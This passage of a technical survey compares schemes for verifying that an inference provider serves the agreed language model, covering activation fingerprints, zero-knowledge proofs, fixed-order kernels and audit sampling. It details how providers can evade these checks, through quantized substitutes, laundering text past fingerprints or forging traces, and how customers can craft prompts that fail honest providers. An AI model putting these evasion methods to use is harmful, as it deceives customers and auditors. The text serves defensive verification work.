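Baser and colleagues used the idea in two attacks. In one, they added noise to a layer's weights, small enough to leave the largest entries of the final activation in place. In the other, they searched for small edits to the text, such as a swapped name or a reversed negation, that changed its meaning but hardly affected those entries. The strictest version of the text attack also copies the largest entries from an honest run, which requires running the real model and so saves the attacker no computation. A TOPLOC verifier recomputes the activations for the text it receives, so the copied entries pass only if the honest and altered texts produce nearly the same large entries.

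*TensorCommitments* claims in its abstract to improve robustness by up to 48 percent over the best earlier method, but this figure is only the gain in detection accuracy over TOPLOC for prompt tampering.

For a customer worried about cost-cutting, a smaller experiment in the same paper matters more. Baser and colleagues tested three ways for a provider to save computation, and the two schemes detected them at these rates:

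| Shortcut | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping layers | 97% | 99% |
| Low-rank approximation | 73% | 92% |
| 4-bit integers | 62% | 90% |

If TOPLOC misses more than a third of 4-bit runs, its original thresholds are too loose for the most common kind of substitution, as Karvonen and colleagues also concluded. The exact rates may be unreliable, as may the paper's overall comparison, which reports an implausible zero for the complete activations.

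TensorCommitments also has a tolerance, and Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors within it. They also tested attacks by a provider who knows how the verifier chooses which layers to audit. When the verifier always audited the layers with the most influence on the output, all the attacks escaped, but only 4 percent both escaped and changed the output. When it chose layers at random, 20 percent escaped, and 11 percent both escaped and changed the output.

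Baser and colleagues focus on the misses that change the output, and by that measure it is best to always audit the influential layers. Under that policy, a provider could save money by approximating all the other layers, which would leave most outputs unchanged and never fail an audit. To catch this cheating, the verifier has to choose layers at random much of the time.

### Forging a trace from nothing

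Anchuri and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in attacks on their random-path test. The attacker is a provider that serves an answer from a substitute model and then commits to any activations it likes. It knows the real model's weights and tries to find activations that fit them.

The experiment on the small iris classifier, with 50 forgery attempts for each of 125 inputs, shows how much depends on the tolerance. With a threshold of 0.001, 79 percent of the forgeries passed at the output layer, but none passed at every one of the three layers. Raising the threshold to 0.0046 let 2.5 percent pass at all three, and raising it to 0.308 let every forgery pass.

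They then attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, using about two dozen prompts of at most 10 tokens and 30 attempts for each. They checked the forged traces along roughly 3.5 million paths. The best path scored 0.373 and the average was 0.410, where 0 would be a perfect forgery.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attack was a poor one. In another experiment, Anchuri and colleagues compared the Chat model with the base model it came from, without any forgery, and the average difference per block ranged from 0.013 to 0.267. So an attacker would have come closer by submitting the base model's activations than by forging new ones. The search only adjusted an input until the output matched its target. A better attacker would also directly reduce the discrepancies that the verifier checks.

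In another attack, the provider starts from the real model's output, swaps the most and least likely tokens, and adjusts the activations to fit. The smallest discrepancy was 0.031, about a twelfth of the best score for a forged trace. A verifier with a tolerance below 0.031 would catch all of these attempts, but nobody has established what tolerance honest runs of a language model need in this protocol.

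A provider that only wants to change an answer can run the real model and overwrite a single activation, without forging a whole trace. Checking one random path will almost always miss the change.

### When imitating the last layer does no harm

Ong and colleagues argue that a pruned model with the same last activations as the original would be just as good. Their argument applies to any imitation that takes less compute to run, because if two models produce the same last activation for every input, no customer could tell their answers apart.

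The argument holds only if the activations are closer than TOPLOC requires. In the example with 4,096 entries, errors of 0.01 were harmless when their signs were random but doubled a token's odds when they all pushed in the same direction. A network that got only the largest entries right could pass TOPLOC's check and still write bad text.

The imitation also has to match the original on every input. A pruned model might match it on everyday English but do much worse on Finnish legal text. A verifier who samples ordinary traffic would rarely detect this, even if customers who write in Finnish regularly noticed it.

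Finally, the argument assumes that the provider picks its tokens from the same activations that it reports. A provider could instead let a small model write the text and train a second network to predict the large model's fingerprint for it, so that the text passes the check. This would be worthwhile only if the predictor needed less compute than the single prefill that laundering takes. The predictor would also have to respond to small changes in the text, because a hidden three-word instruction changed at least 67 of TOPLOC's 128 exponents. Liu's attempts to train a substitute to reproduce another kind of fingerprint never got below 2.8 times the threshold, and so far laundering looks like the easier fraud.

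Anchuri and colleagues rely on a related claim from research on comparing neural networks, that two models with different outputs must also differ internally at some layer. But two models can have quite different internal activations and still give the same outputs. A pruned model that matched the original's last layer exactly would pass TOPLOC but fail TAO or the random-path test, because its intermediate values wouldn't fit the agreed weights.

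Whether different weights that produce the same outputs should fail verification depends on what the verifier wants to know. Someone who pays for answers loses nothing if the answers are the same. But a regulator who has certified a particular set of weights needs to know that the provider runs those weights, and matching outputs on the tested prompts don't prove that.

### Prompts that make an honest provider fail

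A customer can also exploit the tolerance. If a failed check brings a refund or costs the provider a deposit, the customer gains by finding prompts on which honest machines differ by more than the threshold.

To work against TOPLOC, a prompt has to disturb the activations themselves. Near-ties between tokens don't help, because the verifier rechecks the finished text. There are reasons to think such prompts exist. Shi's simulations of a bf16 program needed 20 times more tolerance for inputs with values close to zero than for ordinary ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, a near-tie in the router can send a token to a different expert, which changes far more than the last digits of the activations. The worst honest TOPLOC proof had 28 mismatches out of an allowed 38, even though nobody had looked for such a prompt.

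The search is easy to organize if the model is open-weight, because the customer can run prompts on two of its own GPUs, compare the activations, and submit only the prompts with the largest differences. In the SYNTHETIC-2 run, about one sample in 108,000 led to a penalty. If the prompts caused those failures, rather than faulty machines, someone trying prompts at random would need about that many attempts to find such a prompt. That's a lot of computing for one refund, but the customer could reuse the prompt, and a directed search should need fewer attempts.

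Yao and colleagues report that 1,000 honest runs under the measured profiles raised no disputes. They drew the inputs from standard datasets, so the result doesn't cover prompts chosen for their instability. They also don't assume that challengers are honest. A hostile challenger would want a ruling based on the measured profile, which comes from only 50 inputs per model.

A verifier can defend an honest provider by rerunning a failed answer on another machine with the provider's configuration. If two trusted machines disagree as much as the provider and the verifier did, the prompt caused the failure. The verifier can also give failures on prompts the customer chose less weight than failures on prompts it drew itself.

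Another defense is a tolerance that adapts to the input. Shi's tool calculates one for each input, and TAO's theoretical bounds also adapt because they grow with the size of the numbers in each sum. The probabilistic version of these bounds is less safe here because it assumes independent rounding errors, and a hostile customer can search for inputs that violate this assumption. The worst-case version should accept any honest run that follows the standard rounding rules, whatever the prompt. But 6 to 13 percent of the attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded under this version, so a verifier who adopts it to protect honest providers also allows dishonest ones the largest deviations.

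## What checking costs beside zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves that it carried out one exact calculation. It can't make a valid proof if any of the numbers are wrong, so it has no tolerance to exploit. These proofs require far more resources than fingerprints, but published comparisons have exaggerated the gap by mixing up four quantities: the provider's extra computing, the bytes it sends, the verifier's computing, and work done only once per model.

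### What TOPLOC costs each side

Ong and colleagues report that making the proofs takes 0.26 milliseconds per token for Llama 2 13B. An A100 takes about 13 milliseconds just to read that model's weights from memory, which it must do in every decoding pass. The proofs therefore add about 2 percent to decoding time when the GPU serves one customer. Jaghouar and colleagues reported that the proofs lowered throughput by about 1 percent in the INTELLECT-2 run. The provider also has to store each token's activation, about 10 kilobytes, until it has built the proof.

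The proofs add very little data, at about 8 bytes per token. A 1,024-token answer needs 32 proofs of 258 bytes each, for a total of 8,256 bytes, roughly twice the size of the text.

The verifier does most of the computation for a check, because it has to run a prefill. Ong and colleagues report a validation time of 81 milliseconds, about what an A100 needs at its rated speed to process 1,000 tokens with this model. They report the same time for a check that compares raw activations, so evaluating the polynomial adds almost no time.

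The verifier must also have the model loaded. *Maverick* (2026), which describes another way to check a server's work, reports that reading 32 gigabytes of weights from a solid-state drive took more than 7 seconds. At that speed, loading the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model would take half a minute. The recheck is therefore quick only for a verifier that checks many answers in a row or runs the model anyway.

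### Why the estimates of the saving differ so much

Karvonen and colleagues put the saving at three to five times. Prime Intellect put it at 25 times in the SYNTHETIC-2 run, but has also advertised up to 100 times. All three figures can be right because the saving depends on how efficiently the provider decodes.

An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory and do about 990 trillion bf16 operations per second. Llama 3.1 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights, and each token takes about 16 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight. A decoding pass for one customer therefore takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 such passes, or 4.8 seconds. A prefill over the same 1,000 tokens reads the weights once and does all the arithmetic in about 16 milliseconds.

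If the provider decodes for several customers at once, they share the reading time:

| Customers decoded together | GPU time per 1,000-token answer | Compared with the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 seconds | 300 times as long |
| 12 | 0.4 seconds | 25 times |
| 64 | 0.075 seconds | 5 times |

Real GPUs don't reach their rated speeds, and decoding also has to read the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Still, a claim that verification takes 100 times less GPU time than generation is probably based on a provider that decodes for only a few customers at a time. For a busy commercial provider, it is safer to assume three to five times less.

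### Checking a calculation without repeating it

With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider does most of the computation. The verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights, because it checks the calculation without repeating it.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in 1977 shows the idea for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a provider claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 3), and computes Br = (23, 31) and then A(Br) = (85, 193). It compares this with Cr, which is also (85, 193). If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (85, 196). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes 69 billion.

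*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses the sumcheck protocol, a more elaborate relative of this test. The provider commits to the matrices and proves their values at random points, so the verifier never handles the matrices.

These tests need exact arithmetic, because in floating point A(Br) and Cr would differ slightly even for an honest provider. Proof systems therefore turn the model's numbers into whole numbers and calculate modulo a prime, as TOPLOC does for its polynomial. That creates a new way to cheat. Modulo 17, 21 and 4 are the same, so a provider could replace a true result of 21 with 4 and still pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and that has to show, for every step, that the numbers stay too small to wrap around.

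Functions like softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, aren't made of sums and products alone. For these, the provider looks up results in a table and proves that every entry it used is really there. If it used entries 3, 5 and 3, it reports that entry 3 occurred twice and entry 5 once, and the verifier tests at a random x whether

1/(x + 3) + 1/(x + 5) + 1/(x + 3) = 2/(x + 3) + 1/(x + 5).

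An entry from outside the table would leave a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match, unless the number of times it occurs equals the prime, because its count is then zero modulo that prime. This is a concern for Solberg because a 16,384-token text takes about 700 billion lookups in a 32-billion-weight model. The system splits them into groups that each contain fewer lookups than the prime.

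### The weeks that zkLLM doesn't take

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on models with up to 13 billion weights, using texts of 2,048 tokens and one A100. These are their results for Llama 2 13B:

| Step | Time | Data | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider commits to the weights | 986 seconds | 11 MB | once per model |
| Provider proves the inference | 803 seconds | 188 kB | once per text |
| Verifier checks the proof | 3.95 seconds | | once per text |

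Ong and colleagues present the 986 seconds as the time to generate a proof and the 803 seconds as the time to validate it. They multiply both by 2,000 tokens and conclude that one answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate. Karvonen and colleagues correctly label the two figures as commitment and proving times, but repeat the multiplication.

The provider commits to the weights once, however many answers it serves, and a single proof covers the whole 2,048-token sequence. The model can process a finished answer in one pass, as in the verifier's prefill, so each token doesn't need its own proof. A 2,000-token answer therefore takes about 13 minutes to prove and 4 seconds to check. The estimate of 18 days for checking is about 400,000 times too high.

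The size comparison has the same problem. Ong and colleagues list 11 megabytes per token for zkLLM and call TOPLOC's overhead "millions of times lower". But 11 megabytes is the size of zkLLM's commitment to the whole model. For a 2,048-token text, zkLLM's proof takes 188 kilobytes, about 11 times as much as the 16.5 kilobytes for TOPLOC's proofs.

TOPLOC still requires far less computing from the provider than zkLLM. At 0.26 milliseconds per token, it takes about half a second for 2,048 tokens, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM. Few customers would wait 13 minutes for the proof of an answer that took seconds to generate, or providers pay to compute it.

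### FlashProve

Proofs have since come to require much less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The paper's first author, Roy Rinberg, also worked on DiFR. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

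Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs:

- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes 18.78 megabytes.
- Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

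The speed of 110 tokens per second depends on proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17 tokens per second for a request proved alone, so a customer who wanted the proof immediately would wait about a minute. In a full batch, the wait is closer to four minutes, but each request uses only 9 seconds of GPU time, which costs less than a cent at $3 per GPU-hour. The prover also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, from which it streams the weights to the GPU layer by layer.

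Per token, FlashProve uses about 1/44 of the GPU time that zkLLM did on a model with slightly fewer active weights, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Its proofs are far larger. FlashProve's 18.78 megabytes are about 2,300 times the 8,256 bytes that TOPLOC needs for 1,024 tokens.

The limit of 16 million requests exists because FlashProve's commitment hides the weights and can serve only a fixed number of batches, 688,127 according to Solberg. A single H100 running full batches nonstop would take nearly five years to use them up. The 39 minutes of set-up are negligible when spread over that many requests.

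Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in FP8 with vLLM on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song describes the vLLM baseline as prefill time. If so, the overhead is lower relative to the provider's actual work, because generating an answer takes more GPU time than prefilling the same tokens. DiFR puts that difference at three to five times, so proving a generated answer would take roughly 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as generating it.

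"Tokens per second" can also overstate what FlashProve proves, because it counts every token the model reads, including the prompt. Solberg explains that a proof checks only one token by default, the greedy choice that follows the text. A small model could have written everything before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an answer that the provider cut short passes as a shorter answer. The default proof therefore leaves much the same gap as an activation fingerprint does when a provider launders text, despite its much stronger cryptography.

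### What the extra cost buys

Unlike TOPLOC, FlashProve works for closed models. Its proof reveals nothing about the weights, and anyone with the 6.5-megabyte commitment can check it. An outside evaluator who has tested a model could use it to confirm that the company is still serving the same one.

Checking a proof also takes less equipment than rerunning the prefill, though the computing is no cheaper. If proving a request takes 9 GPU-seconds, and that is 72 times as much GPU time as a prefill, a verifier with the weights could recheck the same 1,024 tokens in about 0.13 GPU-seconds. FlashProve's verifier takes 21 seconds on one processor core, which costs about the same to rent as that GPU time. But the recheck needs several data-center GPUs with 400 gigabytes of weights already loaded, while an ordinary computer can check the proof.

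The protocol's security rests on mathematics rather than on thresholds calibrated with a few GPUs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol accepts honest work, rejects false statements except with negligible probability, and hides the weights. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

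### Proving a different model from the one in service

FlashProve deals with rounding by replacing the floating-point model with a function on whole numbers, in which every rounding step is fixed and the results of nonlinear steps are read from tables. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, so the output doesn't depend on the GPU or the batch size, and the verifier needs no tolerance.

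But providers serve models in floating point, and the whole-number version sometimes picks different tokens. Solberg reports that FlashProve's greedy choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit copy chose a different token from the full model at 7 to 8 percent of positions. The results aren't strictly comparable, because Solberg used Wikipedia text with greedy choices, while Karvonen and colleagues used the models' own answers with a shared random seed. Still, they suggest that the whole-number model differs from the original about as often as the cheaper copies that fingerprints are meant to detect.

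If the provider serves the floating-point model, some honest answers won't match the whole-number version, and the provider can't prove them. Song points out that these failures also leak information, since whether a proof is possible depends on the hidden activations. The provider can avoid both problems by serving the whole-number model, but then the customer should know how good that model is.

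Sable takes this route. Its proof covers every token of the answer, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed that the provider didn't choose. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number model's greedy choice matched the bf16 model's at 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. The loss on benchmarks was smaller, with Sable staying within 1.6 points of bf16 on MMLU and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for two Qwen3 models.

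Using whole numbers doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. In zkLLM, the perplexity of Llama 2 13B rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. But zkLLM keeps 16 binary places and calculates modulo a prime of about 255 bits, which makes every operation slow. Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers modulo a 31-bit prime and is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

On one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, which cost 6.4 cents. Across its tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model on the same tokens. Long texts take more time per token because the work in attention grows with the square of the length. Proving 16,384 tokens took 253 seconds as four separate texts and 398 seconds as one. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens avoids this slowdown but rules out most long conversations.

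Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 141 megabytes and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, so the system suits open-weight models and auditors who can handle large files.

Song tries to prove the floating-point model that the provider actually runs. This brings back the tolerance, because each proved step may differ from the exact result by a permitted rounding error. Proving also currently takes a lot of compute. One proof for Qwen3 0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, even though it covered only a random sample of the computation.

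*Maverick* (unrelated to the Llama model) avoids this overhead by having the client take part while the model runs. The server does the large matrix multiplications, and the client checks the results as they arrive. According to *Maverick*, the server does no work beyond the inference itself. The client needs up to 7 gigabytes of memory and about 1.5 seconds per request to renew the data for its checks.

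### Making the GPUs agree exactly

Fixed-order kernels like those of Thinking Machines let a verifier drop the tolerance without a cryptographic proof. Karvonen and colleagues write that verification then becomes simple, because the verifier can rerun the model once and check that the scores or tokens match exactly.

The provider would need to send only the text. With greedy decoding or a shared seed, only one token is correct at each position, so the verifier's prefill would reveal the first token that the agreed model wouldn't have produced. This catches laundered text, which activation fingerprints miss. A quantized copy would go undetected only if it produced the same token every time, in which case the customer would have received the correct text. If the verifier also wants to confirm the activations, a 32-byte SHA-256 hash is enough.

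Fixed-order kernels slow down the provider's service. In a September 2025 test by Thinking Machines, Qwen3 8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with vLLM's usual kernels and 42 seconds with the fixed-order ones, about 60 percent longer. A first version took 55 seconds, and the developers hadn't yet put much effort into speed, so the slowdown should shrink. For now, it is far larger than TOPLOC's 1 percent but far smaller than the slowdown from a zero-knowledge proof.

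Hardware is the harder limit, because the provider and the verifier still need the same software and the same type of GPU. A network like SYNTHETIC-2, with GPUs ranging from gaming cards to H200s, would have to find a matching verifier for each type. Commercial providers would have to give up their own kernels, which often make their service fast.

Whole-number models don't have this limit. Sable's function must give the same result on different GPUs, so a verifier with the weights could rerun it and check that the answers match exactly. The provider wouldn't have to generate proofs, but the customer would have to accept the loss of accuracy.

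### The costs side by side

The table uses each scheme's own test model, so the sizes and times are only roughly comparable.

| Scheme | Provider's extra computing | Data sent | Verifier's computing | Done once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | about 1% | 8,256 bytes for 1,024 tokens | one prefill on a GPU | verifier loads the weights |
| Fixed-order kernels | about 60% | none beyond the text | one prefill on the same type of GPU | verifier loads the weights and matches the software |
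| zkLLM (Llama 2 13B) | 392 GPU-seconds per 1,000 tokens | 188 kB for 2,048 tokens | 4 seconds | 16 minutes to commit |
| FlashProve (Llama 4 Maverick) | 9 GPU-seconds per 1,000 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 seconds on a CPU | 39 minutes to commit |
| Sable (Qwen2.5-32B) | 23 GPU-seconds per 1,000 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one CPU core | a public commitment to the weights |

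TOPLOC and the fixed-order kernels add overhead to every answer, because the provider has to use them while the model is generating. FlashProve works on finished text, so a provider that had to prove only one request in a hundred would need about a hundredth of the computation required to prove them all.

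## From a single check to an audit

Each of these schemes checks one text at a time, but a customer or regulator usually wants to know whether the provider runs the tested model for every user, every day.

### Which weights the check refers to

A TOPLOC proof consists of a modulus and 128 coefficients, none of which identifies a model. The verifier compares them with activations from whatever weights it has loaded. If the provider serves a 4-bit copy and the verifier has downloaded the same 4-bit copy by mistake, every check passes. Adding the model's hash to the proof wouldn't help, because the provider could put any hash there.

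So the verifier has to confirm that its own copy is the tested model. An ordinary cryptographic hash is enough for that, because weight files are copied rather than recomputed and there is no rounding noise to tolerate. Whoever tested the model publishes the SHA-256 hash of the weight file, and the verifier checks that its own file has the same hash. If the hashes match and the provider's fingerprints agree with the verifier's activations, the fingerprints fit the tested model to within the tolerance. Unlike the hash comparison, the fingerprint check is approximate, so a light fine-tune may still pass it even though its file has a completely different hash.

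INTELLECT-2 needed a new hash of this kind for each checkpoint, because training kept changing the weights. The training nodes published a reference hash with each 62-gigabyte checkpoint and sent the checkpoint out in pieces, which took 14 minutes on average. Each contributor's machine reassembled the pieces, computed the SHA-256 hash and compared it with the reference. If the two differed, the machine discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one, since a second download would probably have finished too late. Jaghouar and colleagues added this step because contributors risked a penalty for using the wrong weights. A dishonest contributor could skip it, so the TOPLOC check was still needed to detect wrong weights.

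The published record should also specify the agreed model, including its weights and quantization. The service engy, which pays GPU owners to run open-weight models, publishes a Merkle root for each model's weights and quantization. Its setup instructions use an 8-bit checkpoint of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so a provider that runs 8-bit weights for that model is doing what it promised.

### Why the provider has to commit first

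If the provider sends fingerprints only when the verifier asks for them, it can write every answer with a small model and run the agreed model over only the few answers the verifier picks. In the earlier example, honest decoding took 1 unit of compute, while a provider that wrote its answers with a small model and had to fingerprint all of them used 0.35. If the verifier asks about one answer in a hundred, that provider's average falls to about 0.10.

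If the provider can recognize the verifier's requests, it can answer those with the real model. SVIP has this weakness because the user requests the evidence after the service. In a comparison by Liu, all 11 dishonest providers tested escaped an SVIP-style check this way.

Liu's own scheme makes the provider publish a Merkle root of its records with the answer, before the verifier chooses which positions to open. The records include hashes of the prompt and the answer, so the provider can't attach them to another conversation later. TOPLOC also fixes the evidence in advance if the provider sends a proof with every answer. To save bandwidth, the provider could keep the proofs and send only a 32-byte Merkle root of them every hour. The proofs for a million 1,000-token answers take up about 8.5 gigabytes, and the provider would send only the ones the verifier later selects.

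The verifier also has to know that the committed text is the text the customer received. Otherwise, a provider could send customers altered answers while committing to the text the real model wrote. Customers can expose this by hashing the answers they received and comparing those hashes with the committed ones.

Jin and colleagues warn that if the verifier starts checking while the provider is still working, the provider can observe how often checks come and cheat where they seem rare. They recommend drawing the sample only after the provider has submitted all its commitments.

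### How many answers to check

Let c be the fraction of requests on which the provider cheats, and d the probability that a check detects the cheating when it looks at such a request. A randomly chosen request exposes the provider with probability cd, and so fails to expose it with probability 1 − cd. If the verifier audits n requests, all of them fail to do so with probability (1 − cd)ⁿ. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore

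1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ.

Suppose the provider uses a 4-bit copy for 5 percent of its answers, so c = 0.05. In the tests by Baser and colleagues, TOPLOC detected 4-bit integers 62 percent of the time, so d = 0.62. Then cd = 0.031, and 100 audits catch the provider with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent, even though the check misses more than a third of the 4-bit answers.

The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95 percent chance of catching the provider.

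| Share of answers affected | Audits needed if d = 0.62 | Audits needed if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 23 | 14 |
| 5% | 96 | 59 |
| 1% | 482 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4,831 | 2,995 |

A hundred random audits give about as good an estimate of how often a provider cheats whether it has produced a hundred thousand answers or a billion. Random audits therefore work well against a provider that cheats to cut costs, since it has to cheat often to save much, but they are likely to miss one that alters a few answers for a particular customer.

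More audits don't help if d is zero, as it is when fingerprints are the only check on laundered text.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose the provider saves an amount s each time it cheats, the verifier audits a fraction a of all requests, and each detection costs the provider a fine F. A provider that cares only about money loses by cheating if

a × d × F > s.

The fraction c drops out because cheating twice as often doubles both the savings and the expected fines. Suppose cheating cuts the cost of an answer from 1 cent to half a cent, the verifier audits 1 percent of requests, and d is 0.62. The fine then has to exceed 0.5 / 0.0062, or about 81 cents, which is about 160 times the saving from one answer but still a small sum.

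The calculation changes if the provider can leave before the results arrive and the verifier can only keep a deposit. A provider that handles 10 answers per second and cheats on all of them saves $4,320 in a day, so the deposit has to be larger than that if checking takes a day. If checking takes a minute, the provider saves only about $3 in that time. Faster checks can therefore do more than a higher audit rate to keep the deposit small.

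False positives can lead to penalties for honest providers. At 10 answers per second, a provider serves about 26 million answers a month, so an audit rate of 1 percent means about 259,000 checks. At the false positive rate reported for SYNTHETIC-2, an honest provider would fail between two and three of these checks each month. Fines of 81 cents would be trivial, but losing a $4,320 deposit each time would cost about $10,000 a month, or 4 percent of the cost of the service. If a single failure led to expulsion, the provider would last less than two weeks on average, or about 17 minutes at the 1 percent false positive rate to which Karvonen and colleagues calibrate their detectors.

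A verifier can avoid most of these expulsions by requiring several failures. If a check has a 1 percent false positive rate and the verifier samples 100 answers, an honest provider fails at least once 63 percent of the time but fails five or more times only about 0.3 percent of the time. A provider that serves the 4-bit copy for a fifth of its answers would fail about 13 checks on average, and a threshold of five failures would catch it more than 99 percent of the time. These figures hold only if false positives are independent, so the threshold doesn't protect an honest provider whose GPU regularly produces too much noise.

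### How Prime Intellect organized the checks

In INTELLECT-2, the software selected each contributor's questions using a seed calculated from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of files they had already submitted for that step. Validators could repeat the selection, which stopped contributors from picking easy questions or resubmitting old answers.

A contributor uploaded each finished file with its TOPLOC proofs, and an entry on a blockchain then triggered validation. The validators checked a random sample of the submitted data, usually within a minute. The contributor had to submit the proofs before knowing which answers would be checked. If a file failed, the validators rejected it, and the contributor was penalized and removed from the pool. Jaghouar and colleagues' account doesn't include the share of answers checked or the size of the penalty, so outsiders can't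 tell whether cheating would have been profitable.

Contributors had to trust Prime Intellect, because the validators were trusted machines and one central service, the orchestrator, assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this central control may not suit more open networks.

In SYNTHETIC-2, the orchestrator divided the 1,253 GPUs into many groups based on memory, speed and location, and each group ran its own copy of a model. Prime Intellect says, for example, that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large reasoning model, could run on one machine with eight H200s or on two machines with eight A100s or H100s each.

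Suppose three machines, A, B and C, each hold a third of a model's layers, and the fingerprint of C's output fails. The verifier replays the model one stage at a time:

1. It runs the first third of the layers on the text and compares the result with A's record. They agree, so A did its work correctly.
2. It feeds its own result into the middle third and compares the output with B's record. They disagree, so B is the first faulty machine and its operator pays the penalty.
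3. It stops there. C's output is also wrong, but C started from B's wrong activations and may have done nothing wrong itself.

This presumably requires a fingerprint from each machine, although the announcement doesn't explain the records in detail. A full replay takes no more computing than one prefill, since each stage is only part of the model. But if B and C both cheated, the verifier wouldn't catch C, because checking C requires the complete activations that B sent, and a fingerprint keeps only a small part of them.

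### Use outside Prime Intellect

There is little public evidence that anyone else relies on activation fingerprints in a working service. The clearest examples are two projects on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants, called miners, for computing work.

Miners on engy send a TOPLOC proof with every response. A second check, in which an auditor recomputes randomly chosen matrix multiplications from the published weights, is still "rolling out". The software engy released for independent validators needs no GPU. It confirms engy's signature on the scores and passes them to the blockchain but doesn't recheck any answers, so for now customers depend on engy to check the proofs.

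The other project trains models on answers from miners and uses its own fingerprint, inspired by TOPLOC. According to templarresearch's *grail-v0*, the miner takes the 32 largest entries of a token's activation, rounds them coarsely, multiplies them by random coefficients and adds them up to get one 4-byte number. The validator samples some miners and some of their answers, then compares these numbers at 16 positions. A miner that fails is banned for about two hours.

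The network works in windows of about six minutes, so the ban costs a miner about 20 windows of income. Cheating that doubled a miner's income would become unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeded about 5 percent per window. Validators check each batch one window late, while the trainer is already using it. templarresearch reports that bad data from a single window didn't destabilize training in its experiments.

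This project also provides evidence that laundering happens in practice. Early in the deployment, some miners generated answers with a smaller model and used the correct one only for the prefill. Others altered the first few tokens of an answer to insert the solution, which made the answers much shorter because the model no longer had to reason. The hidden-state check caught neither trick. The validators now also check the probabilities that the correct model assigns to the tokens, especially the 10th percentile. Honest answers sometimes fail this check, so the validators ban a miner only when a large share of its sampled answers fail.

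According to Grail's *Miner Setup*, even an honest miner needs at least two GPUs, one to generate the text and another to rerun the model over that text and produce the proofs. Laundering uses the same arrangement with a smaller model on the first GPU.

### Closed models and private prompts

These networks run open-weight models, and their validators can read the text. With a closed model, the company has to give its weights to an auditor it trusts or let the recheck happen on its own premises. Jin and colleagues choose the second option, with a secure processor that returns only the result of the check. The client then has to trust that processor. It also needs a published hash of the model, and a hash from the company alone shows only that the weights haven't changed since publication. To connect them with a safety evaluation, the evaluator has to hash the weights it tested. (FlashProve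 lets a company prove its work without revealing the weights, but at a much higher computing cost.)

Private prompts are a separate problem, because the verifier needs the whole conversation to recompute the activations. Auditing 1 percent of a chatbot's traffic would mean giving those conversations to an outside party. The provider would also have to keep every conversation until the verifier drew its sample, which conflicts with a promise to delete them immediately.

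Customers with the weights and enough GPUs can recheck their own conversations. Otherwise, an auditor can pose as a customer and send its own prompts, which exposes nobody's data. Those prompts have to look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognizes them can answer them honestly, making c zero for the audited requests even if it is higher for other customers' requests.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit real traffic without exposing it. Taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data center would hash the traffic, and an auditor could later demand that the operator send selected parts to a privacy-preserving facility for checking. A provider couldn't show the auditor a different text from the one it sent to customers, because the text would have to match the hashes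 taken from the wires.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which the facility rechecks a random part of the stored data and releases only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. Neither side has to trust the other's digital hardware, but the design requires simple analog parts that both can inspect, repeated computations to cross-check results, and physical monitoring of the equipment.
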